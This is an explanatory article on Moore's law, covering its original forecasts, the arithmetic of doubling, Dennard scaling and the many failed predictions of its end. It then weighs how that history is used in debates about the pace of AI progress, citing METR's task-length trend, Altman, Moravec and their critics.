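# Moore's law as an analogy for AI progress, and the record of forecasts that underestimated AI

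## What is Moore's law, and what did it predict?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described the pattern in 1965, when the interval was about one year. In 1975 he forecast that it would lengthen to about two years. The doubling continued for decades, despite many predictions of its end, before it slowed. People who expect fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history to argue that skeptics who see a limit just ahead are repeating the mistake of those who kept announcing the end of Moore's law. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what Moore claimed, which was narrower than most popular versions of his law.

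### The 1965 forecast

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon containing many electronic components and the wiring between them. The most important component is the transistor, a tiny switch. Early chips also held resistors, diodes and capacitors, and Moore counted all of these components. Fairchild's first chip, announced in 1961, had four transistors. The lithography engineer Chris Mack writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the only real customers for early chips were NASA and the US military. A chip then cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. When *Electronics* magazine asked Moore to forecast the industry's next ten years, he mainly wanted to persuade readers that chips would make electronics cheap.

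In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reasoned that a simple chip costs about the same to make and package however many components it holds, so each added component lowers the cost per component. Past a certain point, though, adding components raises the cost per component, because a crowded chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect and the factory has to throw away more of its output. Moore described the growth in the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. He put that number at about 50 in 1965, up from about ten in 1962, and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

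Far more integrated circuits worked than critics had calculated, because a defect sits at one spot on the silicon, so neighboring transistors tend to fail or survive together. The critics thought defects would make integrated circuits impractical, since only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that factories made at the time worked. Their calculation assumed that transistors failed independently. Under that assumption, if each transistor works with probability 0.2, a chip that needs eight working transistors has a 0.2 to the eighth power chance of working, or about 1 in 400,000.

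Moore's own expectations were not much better. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled a 1964 panel where a Texas Instruments executive predicted that within about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year (a logic gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step). Moore thought the prediction was perceptive but the number enormous, and it proved far too low. Another panelist predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the round slice of silicon that is cut into chips. Moore and his colleagues thought this was ridiculous, but the industry achieved it.

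Moore's evidence for a yearly doubling was thin, consisting of five data points. The first was a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959, and the last was an unreleased device from the company's laboratory with about sixty components. The points fell close to a line that doubled every year, and Moore extended that line to predict 65,000 components by 1975. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, he said that he had no real sense at the time of how precise the figure was, and that his argument did not need precision.

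The forecast was close. The most complex chip on Moore's updated graph for 1975, an Intel memory device, had about 32,000 components, roughly half the number he had predicted. The count had doubled nine times in ten years, and he had expected ten doublings. But the comparison is inexact. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that by 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex chips available, whereas his 1965 claim concerned the cheapest ones per component. Intel also dropped the memory device after a few months.

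### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting amount, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. Small changes in T matter a great deal. Over ten years, a doubling time of one year gives 2^10, or 1,024 times the starting amount. A doubling time of two years gives 2^5, which is only 32 times. Fifty components would become 51,200 in the first case and 1,600 in the second.

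The first of those figures differs from the 65,000 that Moore predicted, as Tom Halfhill noted in Microprocessor Report (2004). This is probably because the line on the graph starts from one component in 1959, and sixteen yearly doublings from there give 65,536.

Halfhill also ran the formula forward from 50 components in 1965 to 2004, using the doubling times that people most often quote.

| Doubling time | Growth over 10 years | Components predicted for 2004 |
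|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | about 100-fold | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 32-fold | 37 million |

Halfhill compared these predictions with Intel processors that had between 125 million and 592 million transistors, and judged the two-year version the best fit. Solving the formula for T gives a doubling time of about 20 to 22 months over the whole period, an average that includes the much faster first decade.

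Graphs of Moore's law almost always use a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, yearly doubling looks flat for a long time and then nearly vertical, because each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32,000 to 64,000. Taking logarithms of the formula shows what happens to the curve:

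log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the doubling time has changed. Steady growth is easy to see on this scale, but large errors can look small. Moore's forecast for 1975 was too high by more than 30,000 components, which is one step out of sixteen on his graph.

### The 1975 revision

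Ten years after his first forecast, Moore (1975) explained where the growth had come from in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Doubling every year since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant mainly that engineers had reduced the unused space between components.

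That last source was nearly used up. The newest memory chips had almost no unused space left, and Moore thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone. Those two had contributed the factor of 640, or about 9.3 doublings, and cleverness the factor of 100, or about 6.6, so losing cleverness would slow growth by a little under half. Moore rounded this to half and forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components would double every two years.

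Moore was also among the first to forecast that Moore's law would slow, and he was right, though the slowdown came sooner than he expected. He had left the old rate in place for another five years because he knew that Intel had denser memory chips of the same kind on the way. Those chips proved unusable as memories because stray radiation from their own packaging erased stored data. Intel abandoned them, and growth slowed at once. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) concluded that he would have done better to trust his calculation and ignore what he knew of Intel's plans. Without rounding, the calculation implies a doubling about every 21 months, and the actual counts from 1975 to 1995 stayed close to that rate.

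### What people mean by "Moore's law"

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, later coined the name, and its meaning soon changed. According to Tuomi, people in the 1980s described the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. By the early 1990s they were applying it to the power of processors, and later that decade to the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Moore told Scientific American that he had never said 18 months. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the figure to David House, an Intel executive, while Halfhill thought that people had split the difference between 12 and 24 months.

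These versions involve different quantities, which need not move together. Density is the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. Cost per transistor fell as density rose. The price of finished silicon stayed near a billion dollars an acre, by Moore's estimate, so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area halved the cost of each. Mack estimates that the cost of a transistor fell over fifty years from about $30, in 2015 money, to around a billionth of a dollar. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. Computing per dollar is the amount of calculation a dollar buys, and it depends on the other three quantities and on how well engineers design the chip.

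For about thirty years hardly anyone needed to tell these apart, because of a second regularity called Dennard scaling, in which a transistor's power use shrinks in proportion to its area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the relationships. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its operating voltage, by a factor of k. The power it uses when switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. C and V both fall by a factor of k, and the smaller transistor can switch k times as fast, so its power use falls to (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² of what it was. Its area also falls to 1/k² of what it was, so a chip of the same size can hold k² times as many transistors,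 each running k times as fast, and give off no more heat per unit of area.

Each generation shrank the transistor's dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors on a chip and made the clock about 40 percent faster. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. Old programs ran faster on each new computer with no extra effort, and people called that Moore's law too.

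Around 2005 the rule broke down. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were switched off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk, though transistor counts kept climbing. Some commentators took Intel's shift away from faster clocks as the end of Moore's law. Halfhill objected at the time that the law had never been about clock speed, and he was right by Moore's definition. Still, anyone who had been promised ever faster processors could fairly say that an important trend had ended.

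None of these regularities is a law of physics. The number of components on a chip kept doubling on schedule partly because companies planned and spent to keep it going. Other trends in the same industry looked just as regular but did not last. In 1975 Moore remarked that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague later pointed out that this trend implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. A few years after 2000, the largest wafers in use were about 12 inches across.

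Tuomi goes further and argues that Moore's law never accurately described the industry. That seems too strong for component counts, which grew exponentially for decades, though not at a fixed rate. The criticism is fairer when applied to the popular versions of the law. Someone who can choose among three doubling times and several quantities will usually find a combination that fits, so it is hard to say when the law has failed.

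### Measuring progress in AI

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip. AI has no single equivalent unit, but the closest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute depends on how long training lasts, how many chips run at once, how fast each chip is and how much of the time the chips are busy. Better chips are therefore only one way to increase it, and a company can also buy more chips.

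Training compute measures what goes into a model. Researchers mostly measure the model's performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. Unlike a component count, a benchmark score has a ceiling. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Scores then level off even if the models are still improving.

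Some forecasts of AI progress come from superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. Entrants in these tournaments typically give probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. The questions are often about politics and economics, so superforecasters may have no special knowledge of AI.

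## How did predictions of the end of Moore's law turn out?

Predictions that Moore's law is about to end are so common that people in the chip industry joke that the number of people predicting its death doubles every two years. Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, told Cross the joke for *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a report in The Economist in March 2016. It was probably not Lee's own, because the industry blogger Paul McLellan, who read the report that week, wrote in *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law* (2016) that it was a good joke he had forgotten. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes another version from Mark Bohr of Intel, who said that the end of Moore's law is always ten years away, and that it is still ten years away.

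The forecasters who predicted the end of Moore's law had different reasons and were often talking about different quantities. Some of them were right, though the jokes about these predictions suggest that everyone made the same mistake.

### The limit of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. The finest detail they can print limits how small the transistors can be. From 1977 on, industry experts predicted that light would soon be too coarse and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, worked out why these predictions kept failing.

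The experts started from a standard formula in optics:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is the size of the smallest detail, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of the size of the lens), and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens and the resist. In the late 1970s the wavelength was 436 nanometers, the numerical aperture about 0.167 and k₁ about 1, which gives an R of 2.6 microns (a micron is 1,000 nanometers). The experts thought that wavelengths much below 240 nanometers would be impractical. That put the final limit on R at 1.44 microns, and they expected the industry to need X-rays or electron beams before the end of the 1980s.

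A larger lens would also have made R smaller, but it makes focusing harder. The depth of focus, which is the distance over which the image stays sharp, is

D = k₂ × λ / NA²

with k₂ equal to 0.5. Chipmakers wanted D to be three times R, to leave a margin for error. Dividing one formula by the other gives D/R = k₂ / (k₁ × NA). The wavelength cancels out, and a ratio of 3 requires a numerical aperture of about 0.167. The largest usable lens therefore seemed to be the one that the industry already had.

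Over the next decade engineers changed almost every number in this calculation. The machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to raise their numerical aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses arrived in 1978 and did not have this problem. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the business in the early 1980s and built lenses larger than people had thought possible. Chipmakers also got better at controlling focus, until they needed D to be only about equal to R, which allows a numerical aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With a wavelength of 240 nanometers, a numerical aperture of 0.5 and a k₁ of 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 microns, a sixth of the limit the experts had calculated.

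The formula was correct, but Henderson argues that the experts mistook what engineers could do at the time for what physics allowed. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which SemiWiki attributes mostly to a false belief that light could not print details below 0.25 microns.

By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected to reach it within three or four years. Moore agreed in 1995 that he could see no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns. He admitted that he and others in the industry had once said the same about one micron, but he thought that this time the materials would force a change. They didn't force one for a long time. According to ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law*, the industry moved to shorter ultraviolet wavelengths and still larger apertures, put liquid between the lens and the silicon (immersion),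 and printed a single layer in several passes (multiple patterning). It kept using this kind of light through the chips it calls 14-nanometer and somewhat beyond.

Chipmakers eventually needed a different kind of light. Extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which almost every material absorbs, so they need mirrors instead of lenses. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, one pass with such a machine can replace three or four passes with an ordinary one at the 7-nanometer generation. Factories began using them in production around 2019, about thirty years after the date by which experts in the late 1970s had expected ordinary light to become inadequate.

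### Thermal noise and leakage

*End of Moore's law* (Kish, 2002) gave thermal noise as a different reason to expect the end. Thermal noise is the random voltage caused by the heat motion of electrons. Its typical size on a component with capacitance C is √(k_B × T / C), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Shrinking a transistor lowers C, so a transistor with a quarter of the capacitance has twice the noise. Engineers were also lowering the supply voltage to keep chips cool, which narrowed the gap between the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. Laszlo Kish, a physicist at Texas A&M University, argued that noise would eventually flip bits at random, and that this could break Moore's law abruptly within six to eight years, or earlier.

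In 2002, transistors measured about 100 nanometers. Dumé (2002) reported in *Noise threatens Moore's Law* that Kish expected trouble at around 40 nanometers and thought the only remedy was to stop packing transistors more densely.

The argument depended on clock speeds continuing to rise, so another remedy was to stop raising them. Switching power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock frequency. Raising f without producing more heat therefore means lowering V, which makes noise dangerous. Chipmakers stopped raising f, so they could keep V well above the noise and go on adding transistors. According to *Computation using Noise-based Logic* (Kish, Khatri and Horvath, 2010), the industry ran its processors more slowly rather than accept an exponentially growing error rate. Processors in 2010 ran at just over 3 gigahertz (billion cycles per second),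 although transistors of that size should have allowed about 10.

Kish and colleagues conclude that the 2002 forecast was too optimistic because Moore's law, which they measured by clock speed, broke in 2003. But the forecast failed for the number of transistors on a chip, which is closer to what Moore meant. A second forecast also failed. In *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?*, Kish and Li (2005) said miniaturization was close to its limit and cited Intel's difficulties with its 65-nanometer generation, but by 2012 Intel was making 22-nanometer chips.

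Leakage stopped clock speeds from rising before noise could. A transistor's gate is the electrode that turns it on and off, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon below. By the mid-2000s this layer was 1.2 nanometers thick, or a couple of molecules, and electrons were passing straight through it by quantum tunneling. A thicker layer would leak less, but it would also lower the capacitance, which the gate needs to control the transistor. Capacitance is proportional to κ/d, where d is the layer's thickness and κ is the material's dielectric constant, so engineers looked for a material with a higher κ. Moore reported that Intel's experimental layer was 3.0 nanometers thick, with 1.6 times the capacitance and less than a hundredth of the leakage. Because the layer was 2.5 times as thick, this implies a κ about four times as high.

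Chipmakers began using such materials in 2007. Current was also leaking between the two ends of the transistor. In 2012 Intel reduced this leakage by building the channel between the ends as a raised fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. Cross reports that the new transistors switched 37 percent faster than flat ones of the same size and used half the power.

### Later estimates

Moore had learned to be careful about predicting limits. Around 1959 he had concluded that factories could not use wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch, because the quality of the crystal fell so quickly that no chips would work. The industry later used wafers sixteen times as wide. Around the law's fortieth anniversary, people asked Moore when it would end, and he answered, "Not very soon." He said he had always been able to see how engineers would make the next two or three generations of chips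 and could now see four, but he had never been able to see more than a decade or so ahead.

This probably explains Bohr's joke. If engineers can see ten years ahead, the end will always seem at least ten years away. In September 2007, *Moore's Law To Flatten Out* (Mone, 2007) reported that Moore expected the law to expire in 10 to 15 years, or between 2017 and 2022.

That estimate held up fairly well. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's last two chip generations had each taken closer to two and a half years than two, according to The Conversation's *Moore's Law is 50 years old but will it continue*. In February 2016 Nature reported in *The chips are down for Moore's law* that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law. Chip companies had long coordinated their research through a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.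 In its 2015 edition, they forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because smaller ones would no longer be worth the cost, according to MIT Technology Review. The companies did abandon the roadmap, but they kept introducing new chip generations after 2021.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in September 2022 and has repeated the claim since. He said that silicon wafers had become much more expensive and that chips would no longer keep falling in price. In the same month Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, called the law "alive and well". Each had a commercial interest in his view. Nvidia competes on its designs and pays other companies to make its chips, while Gelsinger was trying to restore confidence in Intel's factories.

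| Date | Who | Stated reason | Predicted end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Lithography experts | Wavelength of light | 1.44 microns, in the 1980s | Light printed details well below one micron by 1994 |
| 1994 | Lithography experts | Wavelength of light | 0.2 microns, by about 1998 | Light lasted beyond the 14-nanometer generation |
| 1995 | Moore | Optics and materials | 0.18 microns | Light was printing 90-nanometer chips ten years later |
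| 2002 | Kish | Thermal noise | 2008 to 2010, or earlier | Clock speeds stalled almost at once, but density kept rising |
| 2005 | Kish and Li | Noise and heat | Already close | Intel was making 22-nanometer chips by 2012 |
| 2007 | Moore, quoted by Mone | No new ways to fit in more transistors | 2017 to 2022 | Roughly right for the two-year pace, though density still rises |
| 2016 | Industry roadmap | Cost | 2021 | Shrinking continued, with smaller gains |
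| 2022 | Huang | Rising cost of wafers | Already over | Depends on the definition; better supported for cost than for density |

### What did end

Dennard scaling ended first. It required engineers to lower the supply voltage with every generation, and around 2005 they had to stop. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at least tenfold for every tenth of a volt. For decades this current was too small to matter, but once it became a serious source of heat, engineers could not lower either voltage much further.

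Suppose engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of k, keep the voltage V the same and still raise the frequency by k. Capacitance falls by k, so the power formula gives (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, and each transistor uses as much power as before. The same area now holds k² times as many transistors and produces k² times as much heat. With k at about 1.4, heat per unit of area doubles every generation. Even if the frequency stays fixed, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k, or about 40 percent. This is why clock speeds stopped rising, and why many modern chips have to run below their top speed or with some parts turned off to avoid overheating.

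Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Programmers then had to divide a program's work into pieces that could run at the same time, which is often difficult and for some calculations impossible. Old programs stopped getting faster unless they were rewritten, although the number of transistors on a chip was still growing on schedule.

Intel's two-year cadence lasted about a decade longer. The company's 14-nanometer chips came out in 2014, nearly a year late. It postponed the next generation from 2016 to 2017, then did not ship it in volume until 2019. The industry's own planners had not foreseen such delays. Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert at Argonne National Laboratory, told Cross in 2016 that the industry's roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade.

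It is harder to settle whether the cost per transistor has stopped falling. Moore saw the danger in the same 1995 talk in which he misjudged optics. A typical piece of factory equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a doubling about every three years. He thought money would come to control the pace of progress, because costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue. This forecast was much better than the one about optics. By 2016 an advanced factory cost about $7 billion, and the industry analyst Linley Gwennap told Cross that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint".

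### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Generation names are a poor guide to density because they stopped matching any physical dimension years ago. McLellan pointed out that 14-nanometer transistors are not 14 nanometers. Counts of transistors per square millimeter show a clear slowdown. In late 2025 the densest chips on sale were only about 35 percent denser than Apple's M1 processor of 2020. Doubling every two years would have made them nearly six times as dense. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown, because the M1 was unusually dense for its time and the next generation, called 2-nanometer, was entering mass production but had not yet reached customers. Still, for that generation, manufacturers promised a gain of less than 20 percent in the density of the fast memory built into processors.

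Industry plans also show a slowdown. The successor to the old roadmap once projected that the half-pitch, half the distance from one wire to the next, would reach 8 nanometers in 2028, but it now projects 2033. One reason for the delay is that companies can get some of the benefit in other ways, such as stacking chips or moving the power wiring to the back of the silicon. Kressel's OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?* reports that industry sources expect density to double over ten years instead of two, and that the cost of making each transistor has begun to rise.

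*Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, October 2025) reached the same conclusion about cost. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, had defended the law for more than forty years. He and his father argued in Scientific American in the 1990s that it would continue, and in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* he compared belief in a coming "wall" to a conspiracy theory. His change of mind counts for more than another warning from a habitual skeptic.

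Hutcheson's reason is that the cost of finished silicon per unit area is now rising faster than density. Denser chips made transistors cheaper only while that cost held steady. In a hypothetical example, if density rises by 35 percent and the cost per unit area by 50 percent, each transistor costs about 11 percent more (1.5/1.35 ≈ 1.11). Hutcheson thinks companies will keep shrinking transistors anyway, because customers will pay for more capable chips. High-performance computing, most of it for AI and data centers, brought in 57 percent of the revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, in the third quarter of 2025.

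Whether the predictions came true depends on which quantity they were about. The experts who thought optical lithography would fail in the 1980s were wrong by decades, while someone who predicted in 2002 that clock speeds would stop rising was right almost immediately. People still disagree about which quantity defines the law. According to a commentary TechInsights published after Moore's death in 2023, some people count only the doubling of density, others insist on the two-year interval, and others include the cost of the silicon. Density is still rising, but at well below the pace of doubling every two years. Moore's 1965 forecast, however, was about the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one, and if Hutcheson is right about costs, shrinking transistors no longer raises that number.

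## How is Moore's law used in arguments with AI skeptics?

People who expect fast AI progress draw at least four arguments from Moore's law, often without distinguishing them. Three are analogies between AI and chips, used to infer that AI will keep improving. The fourth is that cheaper computing causes AI to improve. It helps to separate them because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

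### False alarms

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching three microns: "Experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that the end was near." They worried about the wavelength of light, heat, and interference between wires that ran ever closer together. Engineers solved these problems, and in 1996 new articles predicted that progress could continue for only about ten more years. Moravec did not believe those either, and he was right about density, which kept rising long after 2006.

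Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. For decades, well-informed people predicted that chip progress was about to stop.
2. Chips kept improving long after the dates they gave.
3. Predictions that AI is about to hit a wall are like those predictions.

Therefore, predictions of an AI wall deserve little weight.

Moravec used the record only to defend his forecast for computers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared AI scaling to Moore's law in late 2024, when people were debating whether scaling laws (the measured relations between a model's error and the compute, data and size used to train it) had stopped holding. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said that "these are not physical laws. They are just empirical observations that held true", as Moore's law did for a long time. His reply gives both sides some support, since such observations can hold for years and then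 stop, as Moore's law eventually did. Nadella also welcomed the skeptics because he thought the debate would push researchers toward new designs.

The argument depends on the two kinds of prediction being alike. A warning about AI shares the weakness of the old lithography forecasts only if it also treats today's engineering as a permanent limit. For instance, whether developers will run out of text to train models on depends on how much text exists and how well models can learn without more of it, and the history of lithography has no bearing on either.

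A more careful version of the argument treats the record of failed predictions as a starting expectation, which a better-grounded warning can overturn. This caution matters even for chips, where transistor density has risen slowly since 2021. Anyone who dismissed warnings about density that year because earlier ones had been false alarms would have forecast badly.

### AI's own trend

Other proponents say that AI has a Moore's law of its own, without bringing up the chip skeptics. The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times human professionals on tasks, mostly in programming, and works out how long a task can be before an AI agent fails at it half the time. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* reports that this length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every four months toward the end of that period. Agents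 would be able to do a month's work in 2029 if the slower trend continued, or in 2027 if the faster one did.

1. Some measure of AI's ability has doubled at a steady interval for years.
2. Whatever has driven the doubling will continue for at least a few more years.
3. The measure reflects what AI can do in general.

Therefore, AI will soon be far more capable, even if current models look unimpressive.

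The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared people who talk of an AI bubble with those who misjudged COVID-19 in early 2020. In a 2025 essay quoted in PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he recalled that "politicians, journalists and most public commentators kept treating it as a remote possibility" after the trend had made the outcome obvious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) similarly describes most people on a beach carrying on as before after the sea has drawn back ahead of a tsunami.

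Epidemiologists knew that COVID cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others and almost everyone was still susceptible. Nobody has an equally good explanation for why the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, which weakens the comparison. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, which also argues from the trend, concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID, but adds that nobody has a very strong argument for a plateau either. That is a reasonable ground for taking fast progress seriously, though a much weaker one for predicting its timing.

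Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has compared AI progress to Moore's law more than once, including in his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Karpf, in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, calls the essay a manifesto that nobody had properly stress-tested. Clark (2023), in *Moore's law for Everything*, quotes its main forecast that within five years, computer programs would "read legal documents and give medical advice". Chatbots were doing both before the five years were up. Altman also expected smart machines to help build smarter ones, which would accelerate progress.

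Altman (2025) wrote in a post called "Three Observations" that the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold every 12 months, while Moore's law "changed the world at 2x every 18 months". A tenfold yearly fall means that the price halves about every 3.6 months. In his example, the price per token (a short piece of text) fell even faster, by about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, when a tenfold yearly fall would have given about 32-fold over a year and a half. The example is good evidence that prices were falling fast, but not that they were falling at a steady rate.

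Another of Altman's observations shows where the argument is most exposed. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. In symbols,

I ≈ log R

where I is intelligence and R is resources. Each equal step in I therefore requires developers to multiply R by the same factor. If one step costs ten times as much as the last, three steps cost a thousand times as much. Altman thinks investors will keep paying, because the economic value of each step grows faster still. The premise that carries the weight is thus that the cause of the trend will last, and on his account the cause is largely a willingness to spend exponentially growing sums.

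Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis dispute a different premise, that METR's measure reflects general ability. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praise much of METR's technical work but object to how people interpreted it. Some readers had concluded that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks lasting over an hour. Marcus and Davis found this absurd, since models still had trouble counting the letters in a word. The trend in programming has continued, and by March 2026, according to AI Digest, agents could do coding tasks that take people more than fourteen hours. The remaining objection is that success at programming may not carry over to other work.

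Proponents can also choose which trend to cite, the same freedom that made the popular versions of Moore's law so hard to refute. Nadella told an audience in 2024 that AI performance used to double every 18 months and now doubles every six, as Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* reported. METR's task lengths, Altman's prices and the AI performance Nadella described are different quantities with different doubling times.

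### Unknown solutions

Skeptics often ask what discovery will carry AI past its present limits, and usually nobody can tell them. A common reply is that chip engineers could not have answered such a question either. In 1999, when the industry was aiming for transistors below 100 nanometers by 2005, a researcher at Intel warned of physical obstacles with "no known solutions", but chipmakers met the goal. *Is Moore's Law Over?*, a Mind Matters article that doubts the future of both chips and AI, repeats the warning.

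1. Chip engineers often did not know how they would get past the next limit.
2. They got past it anyway.
3. AI researchers are in a similar position.

Therefore, their failure to name the next breakthrough is weak evidence that it will not come.

Moravec summarized the underlying idea as "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way." The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported it with a longer historical record. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, and the trend curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over. "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace," he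 wrote. But the record includes only four transitions between technologies, and he chose the series knowing that computing had kept improving.

Moravec expected devices that exploit the wave behavior of single electrons to start taking over chips within about ten years. The industry instead moved to better insulators and fin-shaped transistors. His prediction still supports the argument, because he was right that some solution would arrive, even though he was wrong about which one.

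His account of the 1970s is less helpful to the argument. The solutions of that decade, he wrote, "had been waiting in research labs for years", while the engineers who ran the factories barely noticed them. Moore, too, could see a few generations ahead. The argument depends on the solutions having been unknown, but often they were unknown only to the people who were worrying in print. The comparison therefore favors AI most when promising methods already exist in laboratories.

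Engineers did not always find a solution. They never found a way to make clock speeds rise as they had before 2005. DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, ran into trouble around 2010, and its density now doubles only about once a decade, even though the industry is rich and has a strong incentive to improve it. Around 2021 several new kinds of memory looked like possible successors, but by late 2025 little was being heard about most of them.

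### Cheaper computing

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, argues that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. This argument, his main one, does not depend on any likeness between AI and chips. As a student in the early 1970s, he worked on computer vision and found his laboratory's machine far too slow for it. He came to the opposite view from his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was short of ideas. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

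1. A shortage of computing power is the main thing holding AI back.
2. Computing power will keep getting cheaper.

Therefore, AI will keep getting better.

Moravec estimated when computers would match the human brain by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion. The retina makes about ten million such detections a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, so a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

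His evidence for the causal premise came from the history of AI. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS, because a growing number of research groups shared the field's limited funding and bought cheaper machines. Progress in those decades was slow. After 1990 the power available to a typical program roughly doubled each year, reaching about 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to read printed text, recognize speech and steer cars across the country. Chess was an exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily even while the rest of the field made little progress.

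Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that Moravec's examples were representative. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought progress there depended on processor speed. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained, where faster machines might not help. He also objected that if computing power per researcher sets the pace, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

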